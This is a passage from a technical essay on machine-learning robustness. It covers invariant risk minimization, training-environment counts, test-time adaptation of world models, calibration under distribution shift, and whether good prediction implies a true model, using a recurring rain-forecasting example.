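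A model can also have a small penalty and still behave badly outside the training data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and the ordinary average-loss model on the rest. The constructed model's penalty is tiny, but it behaves like the average-loss model on data far enough from the training environments.

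Even when the condition is perfectly enforced, it works only with the right environments. If umbrellas had agreed with rain on 90% of days in both A and B, they would have met the condition. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated cases where two sets of features are acceptable given two environments, and adding a third environment rules one out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a harder case, in which two predictors are invariant across all environments. The one with the lower loss in every training environment does worse across the wider family of environments, so neither the condition nor the training loss identifies the better predictor.

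Sometimes no invariant relation exists. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) points out that if hospitals use different criteria for a diagnosis, the same scan can have different labels, which violates the causal assumption behind these methods. In the rain example, if the chance of rain at low pressure were 0.80 in A and 0.78 in B, a strict test would reject pressure too. The forecaster would then have to forecast 0.5 every day, even though pressure is useful in both cities.

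Strict invariance can also reject a signal that would have worked. Jalaldoust and colleagues simulate an outcome that depends on ten causes and some noise, and compare three classifiers:

| Classifier uses | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Error, new environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The causes and an unstable signal | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
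| An effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The last classifier would fail a strict invariance test, because the chance of the outcome given its signal differs slightly between environments. It is still by far the best choice, because the process that produces the signal from the outcome and the other variables doesn't change. A builder can tell this only by knowing how the data arise. Umbrella sales are also an effect of rain, but the way rain affects them differs between cities.

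### How many environments are enough

Early results from these methods were disappointing in practice. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned training on average loss generally did as well as IRM and similar methods. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results partly to theories that assume more environments, or more varied ones, than builders usually have.

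They also argue that the methods are designed to meet conditions that would be sufficient for success but violate ones that are necessary. To succeed, a model must do as well as possible in every training environment, and its features must keep all the information in the input about the stable relation. A penalty that removes differences between environments may also remove some of that information. This could explain why combining several models, or averaging a model's weights over training, has worked better, since these techniques encourage the final model to keep more of the useful features.

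Dwork and colleagues ask how many environments a builder needs if future ones come from the same source as the training ones. They assume only that some available model has a tolerable error everywhere, and they minimize the worst-group error. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

share of new environments where the error is too high ≤ d/n,

where n is the number of training environments. The quantity d, called the domain shattering dimension, measures how freely the available models can trade one environment against another. It is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however one divides the set in two, some model does well on one part and badly on the other. If d is 10, the formula suggests about 200 environments to keep failures to 5%. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower limit, for a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter error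 target.

Their guarantee concerns the share of environments, so a model can still fail in rare ones. If 5% of cities are like C, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen training cities include none, and a 5% chance that 60 include none.

Once such a city is in the data, the choice of objective matters. With 20 training cities, one like C and the others with an average umbrella agreement of 90%, the overall agreement is 86%. Umbrellas then have an average loss of 0.12, which still beats pressure. Minimizing worst-group loss selects pressure instead, because no forecast based on umbrellas gets the worst city's loss below 0.25. Worst-group loss failed with only A and B, and it succeeds here because the data are different.

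More environments can also reduce the amount of data needed from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

cases per environment ≥ a/E + b,

where E is the number of environments, and a and b depend on the model and the accuracy wanted. With a = 10,000 and b = 100, for example, ten environments would need 1,100 cases each and a hundred would need 200, but no number of environments would bring this below 100. Zheng also cites recent work showing that a few very different environments can do the job of many similar ones. His bound on the loss in new environments has a further term for how much they differ from the training ones, which no amount of training data from the old environments removes.

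### Choosing where a world model practices

Builders who train a world model in a simulator can choose the environments it learns from. They can vary the steepness of the ground or the number of objects in a room, and collect more data where the model is weak. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces a method for this called WAKER, which is meant for models that will be used for tasks not yet specified.

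Their aim is to minimize the largest regret, where

regret = return of the best possible policy − return of the policy found with the model.

Regret is fairer than raw performance because a steep hill may limit even the best walker. Rigter and colleagues prove that, whatever the task,

regret in an environment ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × model error there,

if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent finds the best policy according to its model, and the model's encoder keeps everything relevant. The model error is the total variation distance between predicted and real next states, averaged over the states that an agent would visit if it were looking for the model's mistakes. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 guarantees only that regret is below 40 out of a possible 100. The bound is too loose to certify a model, but it gives a reason to reduce the largest error.

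The true error is unknown, so WAKER trains several predictors and uses their disagreement as an estimate. It picks a random environment 20% of the time and otherwise favors those with the most disagreement. This has an advantage over favoring the highest loss, because a purely random environment always has a high loss, but predictors with enough data will agree about its average behavior.

Rigter and colleagues tested each resulting policy in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results:

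| Task | WAKER | Random environments | Hardest environment only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Walking on rough ground | 818 | 749 | 543 |

Average performance was similar or better, so the gain in robustness did not reduce it. On easier tasks, such as standing still on rough ground, WAKER barely outperformed choosing environments at random. Training only in the hardest environment did badly because the model also has to be accurate in the others. WAKER also depended on good exploration within each environment. When the agent collected data by acting at random, its worst-case score at sorting blocks was close to zero whether the environments were chosen by WAKER or at random.

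### Adapting during use

A builder who can't anticipate city C can let the model keep learning there. Suppose the umbrella forecaster gives its past experience the weight of ten sold-out days, nine of them wet. After ten sold-out days in C, one of them wet, its forecast falls from 0.9 to 10/20 = 0.5. After ninety, nine of them wet, it is 18/100 = 0.18. The forecaster needs no invariant signal, but it has to observe the outcomes, and its early forecasts are bad.

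*AdaJEPA* (2026) applies this idea to a latent world model. After each action, the model takes a training step to reduce the difference between its prediction and what happened, and the planner uses the updated model to choose the next action. A single step per transition recovered much of the planning ability the model had lost when appearance or physics changed.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, investigated why this works. They stopped a simulated robot that was pushing an object, tried nine actions from the same state, and compared the predictions with the results. Part of the error, which they call the offset, was the same for every action. If a model predicts that the object will always end up 2 cm further right than it does, the planner will leave it 2 cm to the left of the goal. Correcting the offset therefore helps, even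 though it doesn't change how the predicted outcomes differ.

These are the planner's success rates with an object shape from training and with a new one:

| Model | Familiar shape | New shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| AdaJEPA, predictor only | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| The same, with its offset correction removed | 47.3% | 22.7% |
| No adaptation, plus AdaJEPA's offset correction | 76.7% | 48.0% |
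| No adaptation, minus the average error in the current episode | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| No adaptation, minus the average error from the previous episode | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Fast and slow learning combined | 86.7% | 77.3% |

The offset correction alone accounts for 91% of AdaJEPA's improvement. But a correction carried over from the previous episode is worse than no correction, because the offset depends on where the object is, and successive episodes rarely pass through the same states. Niu and colleagues therefore combine a fast learner, which resets after each episode, with a slow one that learns what many episodes have in common. In the test above, the slow learner had trained on 100 earlier episodes, so part of its advantage comes from extra data.

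Another weakness of adaptation is that the model learns only from the actions actually taken. The driver in the earlier example avoids a short route because the model gives it a crash probability of 0.1. If road repairs reduce the real probability to 0.01, the short route is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, compared with 3 for the long one. But the driver keeps taking the long route, which the model predicts correctly, so the mistake about the short route never shows up in the prediction loss.

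Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with a method called OpTTA, which adapts the model optimistically:

loss = prediction loss + α × planning cost.

The planning cost is the distance from the goal that the model predicts will remain after the planner's candidate plans are carried out. Normally a planner lowers this cost by changing the actions, but here training lowers it by changing the model. This makes the model's predictions about reaching the goal more optimistic, while the prediction loss penalizes predictions that don't fit the data collected so far. If an optimistic plan fails, the result becomes new training data.

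When only the predictor adapted, OpTTA raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a model that didn't adapt, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's prediction loss alone. The shifts included blurred or darkened images, new object shapes and changes in mass. OpTTA didn't consistently predict the agent's own transitions better, so its advantage seems to come from predictions about other actions or from the actions that optimism led the agent to try. Reversing the sign of the planning term makes the model pessimistic. This reduced success from AdaJEPA's 44.7% to 32.7% on one pushing task and from 70.7% to 60.7% on a reaching task.

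Adapting a model can make it perform worse. On a task of moving between two rooms with distorted images, the success rate fell from 61.0% without adaptation to 57.6% with AdaJEPA and 57.2% with OpTTA. Optimism is also riskier on a road than in a simulator, because if the short route's crash probability is still 0.1, an optimistic driver may learn this only by crashing.

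## Accuracy and calibration measured after a shift

A builder can tell whether a robust objective has worked only by testing the model on data that differ from its training data. The easiest way to get such data is to damage the inputs of an existing test. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. Only the pictures change, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. But a model that copes with digital fog may not cope with real fog.

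Data from a new place or a later year are more realistic but harder to interpret. If a chest X-ray classifier does worse at a second hospital, the cause could be a different scanner, different patients or a different share of sick people. A good result there is also only weak evidence that the classifier will do well at a third hospital.

Testers can reword a question for a language model without changing the correct answer. If the model's answer changes, it may depend on something other than the question's meaning, or the model may answer inconsistently even when the wording stays the same. Consistency alone doesn't establish accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version.

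Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier does badly on some kinds of cases, so testers often report accuracy for the worst group. Waterbirds, a data set of land birds and water birds pictured against land or water, has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of birds on their usual background and 60% of the others. If 95% of the test pictures show the usual background, its average accuracy is 93%, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 60%.

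This measure covers only labeled groups, and it tends to be too low when groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in all four groups and each has 50 pictures, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. *Rank2Replace* (2026) uses the four groups for Waterbirds, but for NICO++, another image collection, it treats each of two held-out environments as a single group to avoid very small groups.

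### Why a small gap can mislead

Many studies report the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after a shift. The rain forecasters from the previous section show why this number needs context. Here is the share of days each gets right:

| Forecaster | City A | City B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella sales | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Air pressure | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

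If a builder trained these forecasters in A and tested them in B, the coin toss would tie for the smallest gap, but the forecaster with the largest gap would still be the best in B.

A small change in calibration error can be equally uninformative, since a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in both cities. A useful report gives accuracy and a proper score before and after the shift, along with the change in each.

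### Underconfidence as a cushion

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Of the shifted versions, 95 came from ImageNet-C and two contained new photographs.

On familiar pictures, the recent models were more accurate but less well calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The recent models were underconfident, whereas earlier studies had usually found neural networks overconfident. On ImageNet-V2, one of the sets of new photographs, the recent models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

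Part of this improvement comes from two errors canceling out. A shift usually reduces accuracy more than confidence, which offsets the error of a model that was underconfident before the shift. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 70% and 69%. The difference shrinks from 9 points to 1, although the model has become worse at its task. The rest of the improvement is not cancellation, because the shift also raised confidence relative to accuracy by less in the recent models than in the older ones.

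Correcting a model's underconfidence on familiar data removes its protection against overconfidence after a shift. Temperature scaling on familiar data reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on that data from 0.094 to 0.016. But it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The pattern also depended on the field. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks of every generation were better calibrated than transformers.

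*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on realistic shifts. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs from new locations and mammograms from new scanners. Some models started from random weights, and others from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. The researchers compared five ways of training with ten ways of correcting confidence afterwards.

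Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated, both on familiar data and after a shift. Combining several models also helped. For a single model, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the data used to correct its confidence. This probably works because the correction then has to account for inputs that don't justify high confidence.

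Methods that improved calibration after a shift often worsened it on familiar data. Label smoothing, one of the training methods tested, shows how this can happen. With two outcomes and a smoothing of 0.05, the model trains on targets of 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. If the true chance of rain is 0.8, the forecast with the lowest loss becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.025 = 0.785. The model is slightly underconfident by design, which worsens calibration on familiar days but can offset overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

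### Clean calibration and cloudy skies

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study of satellite and aerial images, suggests that builders can't use tests on clean data to choose a model for its calibration under shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 encoders and trained a small classifier on top of each. They tested these on four data sets, first with clean images and then with artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity.

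On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034. General-purpose encoders had almost the same results, at 83.9% and 0.038. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34%, and almost all of them were overconfident.

Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well rankings of the 16 encoders carried over. τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, and 16 encoders form 120 pairs. For accuracy, τ was 0.39 at the third level of cloud, so about 83 pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, or about 64 pairs, compared with the 60 expected by chance. With so few encoders each value is uncertain, but the agreement also fell as noise and blur became more severe.

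Models ranked similarly on calibration at the third and fifth levels of cloud (τ = 0.72 for ECE), so a test with moderate cloud would have been a useful guide to the rankings under heavy cloud. It would not have shown how every model ranked under other shifts. A small Swin transformer, for example, was the best calibrated under cloud, with an ECE of 0.09 at the third level, but was only average under motion blur.

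None of the remedies tested solved the problem. Temperature scaling and combining several classifiers couldn't counteract the loss of calibration. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Letting the models decline uncertain cases didn't help either, because under the heaviest cloud they were right only 15% of the time, yet their confidence was so high that they would have declined almost nothing.

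The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had more stable representations than the general-purpose encoders. On a scale where 1 means that corrupting the images leaves the geometry of the representation unchanged, they scored about 0.82, compared with 0.61. But they lost just as much information about the task, and their confidence hardly changed. Lehmann and colleagues treat the link between stable representations and overconfidence as a hypothesis, because their evidence is correlational. Still, a builder who rewards a representation for staying the same should check whether it also ignores signs that the input no longer contains the information the model needs.

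Pretraining can improve calibration on average, as Roschewitz and colleagues found, although tests on clean data help little in choosing between pretrained encoders. Their disagreement with Hekler and colleagues over whether models are underconfident is hard to resolve because the two studies used different models, images and sizes of shift. But both suggest that a correction fitted only on clean data is unreliable under a severe shift.

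### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy often carries over to shifted data better than calibration does. If one plots many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, with the axes suitably rescaled, the points sometimes fall close to a straight line. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examined eight shifts and found a strong linear relation for six of them, with an R² of at least 0.95, and a weaker one for the other two, with an R² of at most 0.75.

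The same work found a way to use the line without knowing the right answers after the shift. The builder measures how often each pair of models agrees on familiar data and how often it agrees on shifted data. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one. If 90% agreement on familiar data corresponds to 75% on shifted data, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should get about 75% after the shift. When accuracy doesn't follow a line closely, agreement doesn't either, so a poor fit for agreement gives the builder some warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

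This method can fail when models share a misleading signal. Two forecasters who both rely on umbrella sales would agree every day in city C, where that signal reverses, but be right on only 10% of days. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that with such signals the points form a moon shape instead of a line, and agreement is higher than accuracy.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are sometimes less accurate after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this with handwritten digits whose color was a clue to the label, a clue that was weaker in the shifted test. It happened when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

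The latest evidence is mixed on whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it. In the satellite study, clean accuracy was a moderate guide to accuracy under cloud, but under sensor noise τ fell to 0.05 at the third level and −0.13 at the fifth. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models that predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Eight of them scored almost the same on familiar experiments but differed by up to 0.244 on new ones. In two comparisons, the larger model's advantage was 0.014 and 0.026 on familiar experiments, but 0.104 and 0.172 on new ones. The largest model in each family was still the best, so results on familiar experiments correctly showed which model was better but greatly understated the difference.

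Accuracy on familiar data seems a reasonable guide to performance after a shift when the models' scores differ a lot, the shift is mild and no misleading signal reverses. It is a poor way to choose between models with nearly equal scores.

After a shift, lower log loss does not always mean higher accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) measured the perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, of saved versions of a language model. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.94). After a shift, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities because it had become more confident.

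A more accurate model can have a worse log loss. Suppose one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.999. Its log loss is 1.38. Another is right on 70% and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.7, so its log loss is only 0.61. The first model is better for someone who needs only answers, and the second is better for someone who needs probabilities.

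### World models outside their training data

A world model's prediction error can also be a poor sign of whether its plans will work. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They moved in four steps from recordings used in training to random movements with changed colors, shapes and sizes, and ran 256 trajectories at each step. Prediction error rose with the shift, but at every step the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so no error threshold would have separated them well.

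Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the error, are the main cause of failure. This may explain why success falls from one step to the next, but not why some plans succeed and others fail within a step. Objective mismatch probably contributes to those differences within a step.

They also changed one feature at a time and measured how often three latent world models succeeded:

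| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Color of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Color of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Size of the pusher | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

A new background color, which has no effect on the physics, was among the most damaging changes. The table also shows that the model with the smaller drop can still perform worse. When the block changed color, DINO-WM's success rate fell by only 2 points and LeWorldModel's by almost 29, but LeWorldModel still succeeded more often.

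Training a robot controller to predict video may make it less likely to fail when conditions change. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers trained only to imitate recorded actions with controllers also trained to predict video. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of familiar tabletop tasks, imitation alone worked best. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as the camera angle and lighting after training, adding video prediction raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%. Success rose by 13.3 points when the camera moved, but didn't improve when the robot's starting position or the layout of objects changed.

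The two benchmarks use different robots and tasks, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the opposite results. Recordings from real robots offer some evidence that training with video prediction helps on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the controller trained this way predicted the recorded actions with a squared error of 0.0697, compared with 0.0769 for imitation alone, though no robot carried out the predicted actions.

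Tang and colleagues also altered the predicted video in controllers that take it as input before acting. Mixing noise into the video's content changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the frames lowered success by 6 to 11 points on familiar tasks and by 24 to 32 points after a shift. The controllers evidently relied much more on the order of events than on exact images, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

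### Predicting when a world model will go wrong

A warning of these failures would help even a user who can't prevent them. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies rollouts that look convincing but depart from what would really happen. For example, the paper's model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, and it made the ball in Pong jump back into play after a point. It could also show a future that was plausible for an action other than the one it was given.

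They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and computed three warning signals, none of which needs the right answer:

- how much a predicted latent changes when the model turns it into a picture and encodes that picture again
- how much the prediction still moves during the later steps of generating it
- how much predictions differ between random seeds.

All three signals rise in busy scenes, so each is divided by the usual amount of movement in the scene. Across 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error.

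A model that correctly simulates a fair die gives different predictions with different seeds, so if trust depends on agreement between seeds, it would look less trustworthy than a model that always shows the same face. Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error barely separated good plans from bad ones, so a signal that tracks prediction error may not reveal which plans will fail.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. On ten new tasks, the original model's reconstructions had roughly a hundred times the squared error they had on familiar tasks, and its rollouts were much worse than repeating the last frame. An encoder trained on far more data reconstructed the new tasks well without adjustment, which supports their view.

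They then fine-tuned the model on 50 new trajectories per task, using different ways to collect them. The planner's score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118:

| New data | Rollout quality compared with repeating the last frame | Planner's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the first warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
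| Expert actions | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |

Choosing actions for which the model's estimated prediction error was high gave most of the benefit of expert data. Random actions improved the rollouts almost as much, but with them the planner did worse than with no new data. That drop may be due to chance, since each score averages only three episodes per task. The study was done entirely in simulation, and it is still unknown whether the signals work as well for larger models or real robots.

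### Easy questions asked more than once

Frontier language models rarely fail on easy questions, but some users need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family of variants correctly across repeated tries, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They easily got each family right at least once. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

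Some of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring four right answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 89% of the time. The 86% figure is a fair measure of reliability for someone who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't show that rewording causes errors. Comparing four tries at one question with one try at each of its four variants would isolate the effect of rewording.

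Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries. An error rate of 2% to 4% on this test therefore probably overstates how often the best models fail on easy questions in general.

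## Does good prediction imply a true model?

A model can correctly predict every reading it receives and still be wrong about what produced those readings, at least if truth is more than successful prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether truth is more than that.

On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if the world is the way the belief represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Plato and Aristotle and gives Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". The best argument for the theory is that people can be wrong without ever finding out. Suppose it rained last night on an uninhabited island, and the ground has since dried. Someone who believes the island stayed dry is mistaken, although the belief will never lead to a failed prediction.

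The rival theory of truth that matters most for predictive models is a form of pragmatism, which holds that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts experience. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* defends a similar view, that truth is practical success. Its main argument is that nobody can compare a model with reality itself. Someone who complains that a portrait has the scar on the wrong cheek is comparing the portrait with what they see, which their brain constructs. A psychologist who finds that people misjudge a color is comparing their judgments with instrument readings, which depend on a theory of light. So every check compares one model with another. Acting on a model is different, because something outside all the models can make the action fail.

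The essay argues that beliefs don't correspond to the world just because the world causes them, since the Sun caused Ptolemy's beliefs about its motion and they were wrong. It also accepts that the best model depends on the purpose. For example, Newton's mechanics may suit a cannon maker, and relativity a designer of GPS systems.

Readers objected in the comments that the argument concerns how people find out whether a belief is true, not what makes it true. That seems right. Nobody can check the island now, but it still either rained there or didn't. For someone building a model, the two theories differ mainly over models that predict the same experiences. A pragmatist would call two such models equally true, but on the correspondence theory at most one of them can be true if they conflict. Someone who wants to know whether it rained, and not only what a gauge will show, needs a model that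 is true in the correspondence sense.

### Accuracy as closeness to the truth

Accuracy-first epistemology treats a proper score as a measure of closeness to the truth, although a score that rewards successful forecasts might look like a pragmatist's measure. This school of philosophy grew out of an argument that James Joyce published in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it at length. It starts from the idea that a degree of belief should be as close as possible to the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the square of the distance between the degree of belief and that value.

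Joyce used this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a confidence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it will stay dry. Whether or not it rains, their total Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With 0.5 for each, it would be 0.50. The second pair is closer to the truth in either case, which is a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on betting or practical decisions.

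Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2013 that making accuracy the only goal could require someone to believe one obvious falsehood if doing so made many of their other beliefs more accurate. But for a single proposition that the forecast can't influence, a proper score does measure closeness to the truth.

There are three reasons a model can score well without being true. First, the builder may be scoring predictions of a reading rather than of the state that produced it. Second, different states may predict the same readings. Third, the score covers only the sampled cases.

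### A gauge that misses rain

Suppose the only record of the weather comes from a rain gauge. It never shows rain on a dry day, but it misses 10% of rainy days. Rain still has a probability of 0.8 at low pressure and 0.2 at high pressure, so the gauge shows rain with probability

- low pressure: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- high pressure: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

A model trained on the gauge with a strictly proper score will learn to say 0.72 and 0.18. These are perfect predictions of the readings, and they are calibrated to the gauge, which shows rain on 72% of the days with a forecast of 0.72. But it actually rains on 80% of those days. Here are the average Brier scores against the gauge and against the weather:

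| Forecast, low / high pressure | Scored against the gauge | Scored against the weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.160 |

A builder who tests on held-out gauge readings would choose the forecaster who is wrong about the weather, and more data would only make the builder more confident in that choice. The score correctly favors 0.72 as the better forecast of whether the gauge will show rain, but the user wanted a forecast of whether it will rain.

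Anyone who knows that the gauge misses 10% of rainy days can divide the forecasts by 0.9 and get the right answer. The gauge's own record can't supply that number, though, because several combinations of weather and gauge fit the record equally well:

| Chance of rain, low / high pressure | Rainy days the gauge misses | Chance that the gauge shows rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 / 0.18 | none | 0.72 / 0.18 |
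| 0.8 / 0.2 | 10% | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| 0.9 / 0.225 | 20% | 0.72 / 0.18 |

### Two arrows, one record

Even with a perfect gauge, different models can predict the same data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, note that the joint distribution of two variables doesn't in general reveal which one causes the other. In the rain example, the four kinds of day have these probabilities:

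- low pressure and rain: 0.4
- low pressure and dry: 0.1
- high pressure and rain: 0.1
- high pressure and dry: 0.4.

One model first draws the pressure, with equal chances of low and high, and then draws rain with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.2 if it is high. Another first draws whether it rains, also with equal chances, and then draws low pressure with probability 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones. Both produce the probabilities above, so every scoring rule gives them the same expected score on every question about the recorded weather. But if someone changed the pressure, the chance of rain would change in the first model and stay at 0.5 in the second.

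A model can also explain its records correctly and be wrong about everything outside them. Cases with no data, such as thrown cups for the robot that never throws one, add nothing to the loss, and rare cases add very little.

### Solomonoff's bound

Two mathematical results nevertheless seem to show that good prediction leads toward truth. The older is Ray Solomonoff's 1978 proof that an ideal predictor's total error stays finite even if it makes predictions forever.

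Imagine every computer program that reads a sequence of wet and dry days and outputs a probability for the next one. The predictor gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so that shorter programs count for more. It forecasts with the weighted average of all the programs and increases the weights of those that predict well. The main premise is that the world is computable, meaning that one of the programs outputs the true probabilities. If that program has length L, then

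expected total of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ ½ × L × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 L,

where the total runs over all future days.

The bound holds because the true program is part of the average, so the predictor assigns any sequence of days at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the true program assigns it. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds the true program's by at most L ln 2, however long the sequence. On each day, the expected excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, and for a yes-or-no outcome this is at least twice their squared difference. Adding up the days and dividing by two gives the bound.

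If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. The expected number of days on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700, out of infinitely many. Unlike most results about learning, this one doesn't require the days to be independent or the weather to follow the same pattern forever.

However, only the forecast converges, not the explanation. In one program, the gauge never misses and rain has probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18. In another, the gauge misses 10% of rainy days and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Every possible record has the same probability under both programs, so no record can change the ratio of their weights. If the program with the perfect gauge is five bits shorter because it has no miss rate to specify, it starts with 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the other. That ratio stays the same after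 any number of readings, so in this case the preference for simplicity favors the false explanation.

A defender of Solomonoff could reply that a gauge is an unusually poor source of data. If the records also included wet pavements and the sound of drops on a roof, a program that models real rain and an imperfect gauge might well be shorter than one that models a perfect gauge and explains everything else separately. Collecting many kinds of data therefore makes a true explanation more likely to have the most weight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

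The bound also does not restrict when the errors happen. Suppose the weather follows one rule for a million days and then reverses it. Encoding the reversal might add 30 bits to the true program, which raises the bound by only about 10. But those bits also make the program's starting weight about a billion times smaller than that of the same program without the reversal, and the two predict equally well until the change. A predictor with a million days of excellent forecasts could therefore be badly wrong the next day. The bound covers only the days that actually occur, so it does not guarantee that a predictor that only watches the weather can correctly predict what would happen if someone intervened.

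No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no general procedure can determine what every program will output. A neural network searches a much smaller set of models and doesn't weigh them all. The bound is best read as showing what prediction could achieve with unlimited computing, and even then the predictor wouldn't always identify the true state of the world.

### Agents that cope with shifts

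Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict the effects of changing them.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, and it includes every common cause of those variables. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
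- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect any of the variables that matter to its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Forecasting the weather or carrying an umbrella would qualify, but steering a car would not.
- No single decision rule is best in every possible environment.
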